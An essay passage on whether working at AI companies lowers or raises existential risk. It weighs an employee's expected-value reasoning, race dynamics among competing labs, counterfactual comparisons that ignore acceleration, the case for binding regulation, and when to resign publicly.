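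The argument is weaker for people who make AI more capable. One Anthropic employee who does this work wrote in a forum discussion that it reduces existential risk on balance, but saw about a 25% chance that it was a horrible mistake and immensely harmful. Suppose the work lowers the risk by an amount a if the employee is right and raises it by b if not. It lowers the risk on average only if

0.75a > 0.25b

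so the harm in the bad case must be less than three times the benefit in the good case. "Immensely harmful" suggests that it could easily be more. The employee could reply that the benefit would be immense too, but has to make that argument, because being 75% confident isn't enough.

A critic in the same discussion compared AI companies with the tobacco industry, arguing that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year and superintelligence could kill 8 billion. The employee answered that most colleagues don't expect such harm, so it is unfair to judge them as if they did. Others replied that people who help cause a disaster bear some responsibility even if they meant well, especially if they had heard the warnings. Someone with a high p(doom) can't use the employee's defense because they do expect the harm, so they can justify the job only by what they change.

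Another objection is that everyone can reason this way while the total risk rises. Suppose five companies are racing and the risk is 50%. If any one stopped, the other four would continue with less safety research between them, and the risk would be 52%. If all five stopped, it would be 5%. Each company, and each employee who strengthens it, can truthfully claim to lower the risk by two points by staying, but together they keep it 45 points higher than it would be if all five stopped.

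The comparison can also miss a company's effect on its rivals. Suppose a company keeps the risk five percentage points below what it would be if the company closed that day. Its success then pushes rivals to speed up, so the risk if it closed rises from 50% to 60% and the actual risk rises from 45% to 55%. The company still looks beneficial by this comparison, even though it caused the increase. Both the company and anyone deciding whether to help found a new one should count such acceleration as part of a company's effect.

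Karnofsky replies that AI development today isn't a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would prefer that all of them stopped. Some would be glad if only the others stopped. If one of the five companies would continue regardless, the other four could not reduce the risk to 5% on their own. This is a good answer to the demand that careful companies quit, but it strengthens the case for rules that bind the unwilling company. A careful company that accepts this argument should support such rules even when they would cost it money, and state plainly how much risk remains. If it lobbies against them, it helps preserve the race it cites as its reason for continuing.

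Some people refuse to work at an AI company even if doing so would lower the risk, because they think it is wrong to help endanger people without their consent. This objection applies most directly to building and releasing dangerous systems. It applies less to a researcher who only tests them, though that researcher's reputation may help the company recruit and reassure the public.

People who take such jobs have reason to decide beforehand what would make them leave, such as the company hiding test results or using their safety work mainly to speed up releases. Comparison with a worse replacement will rarely give them a reason to leave, because they can nearly always imagine one. They should also compare staying with resigning publicly, not just with leaving quietly. After Coxon resigned publicly, for example, several leading researchers stated their own estimates of the risk, which they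 might not otherwise have done.
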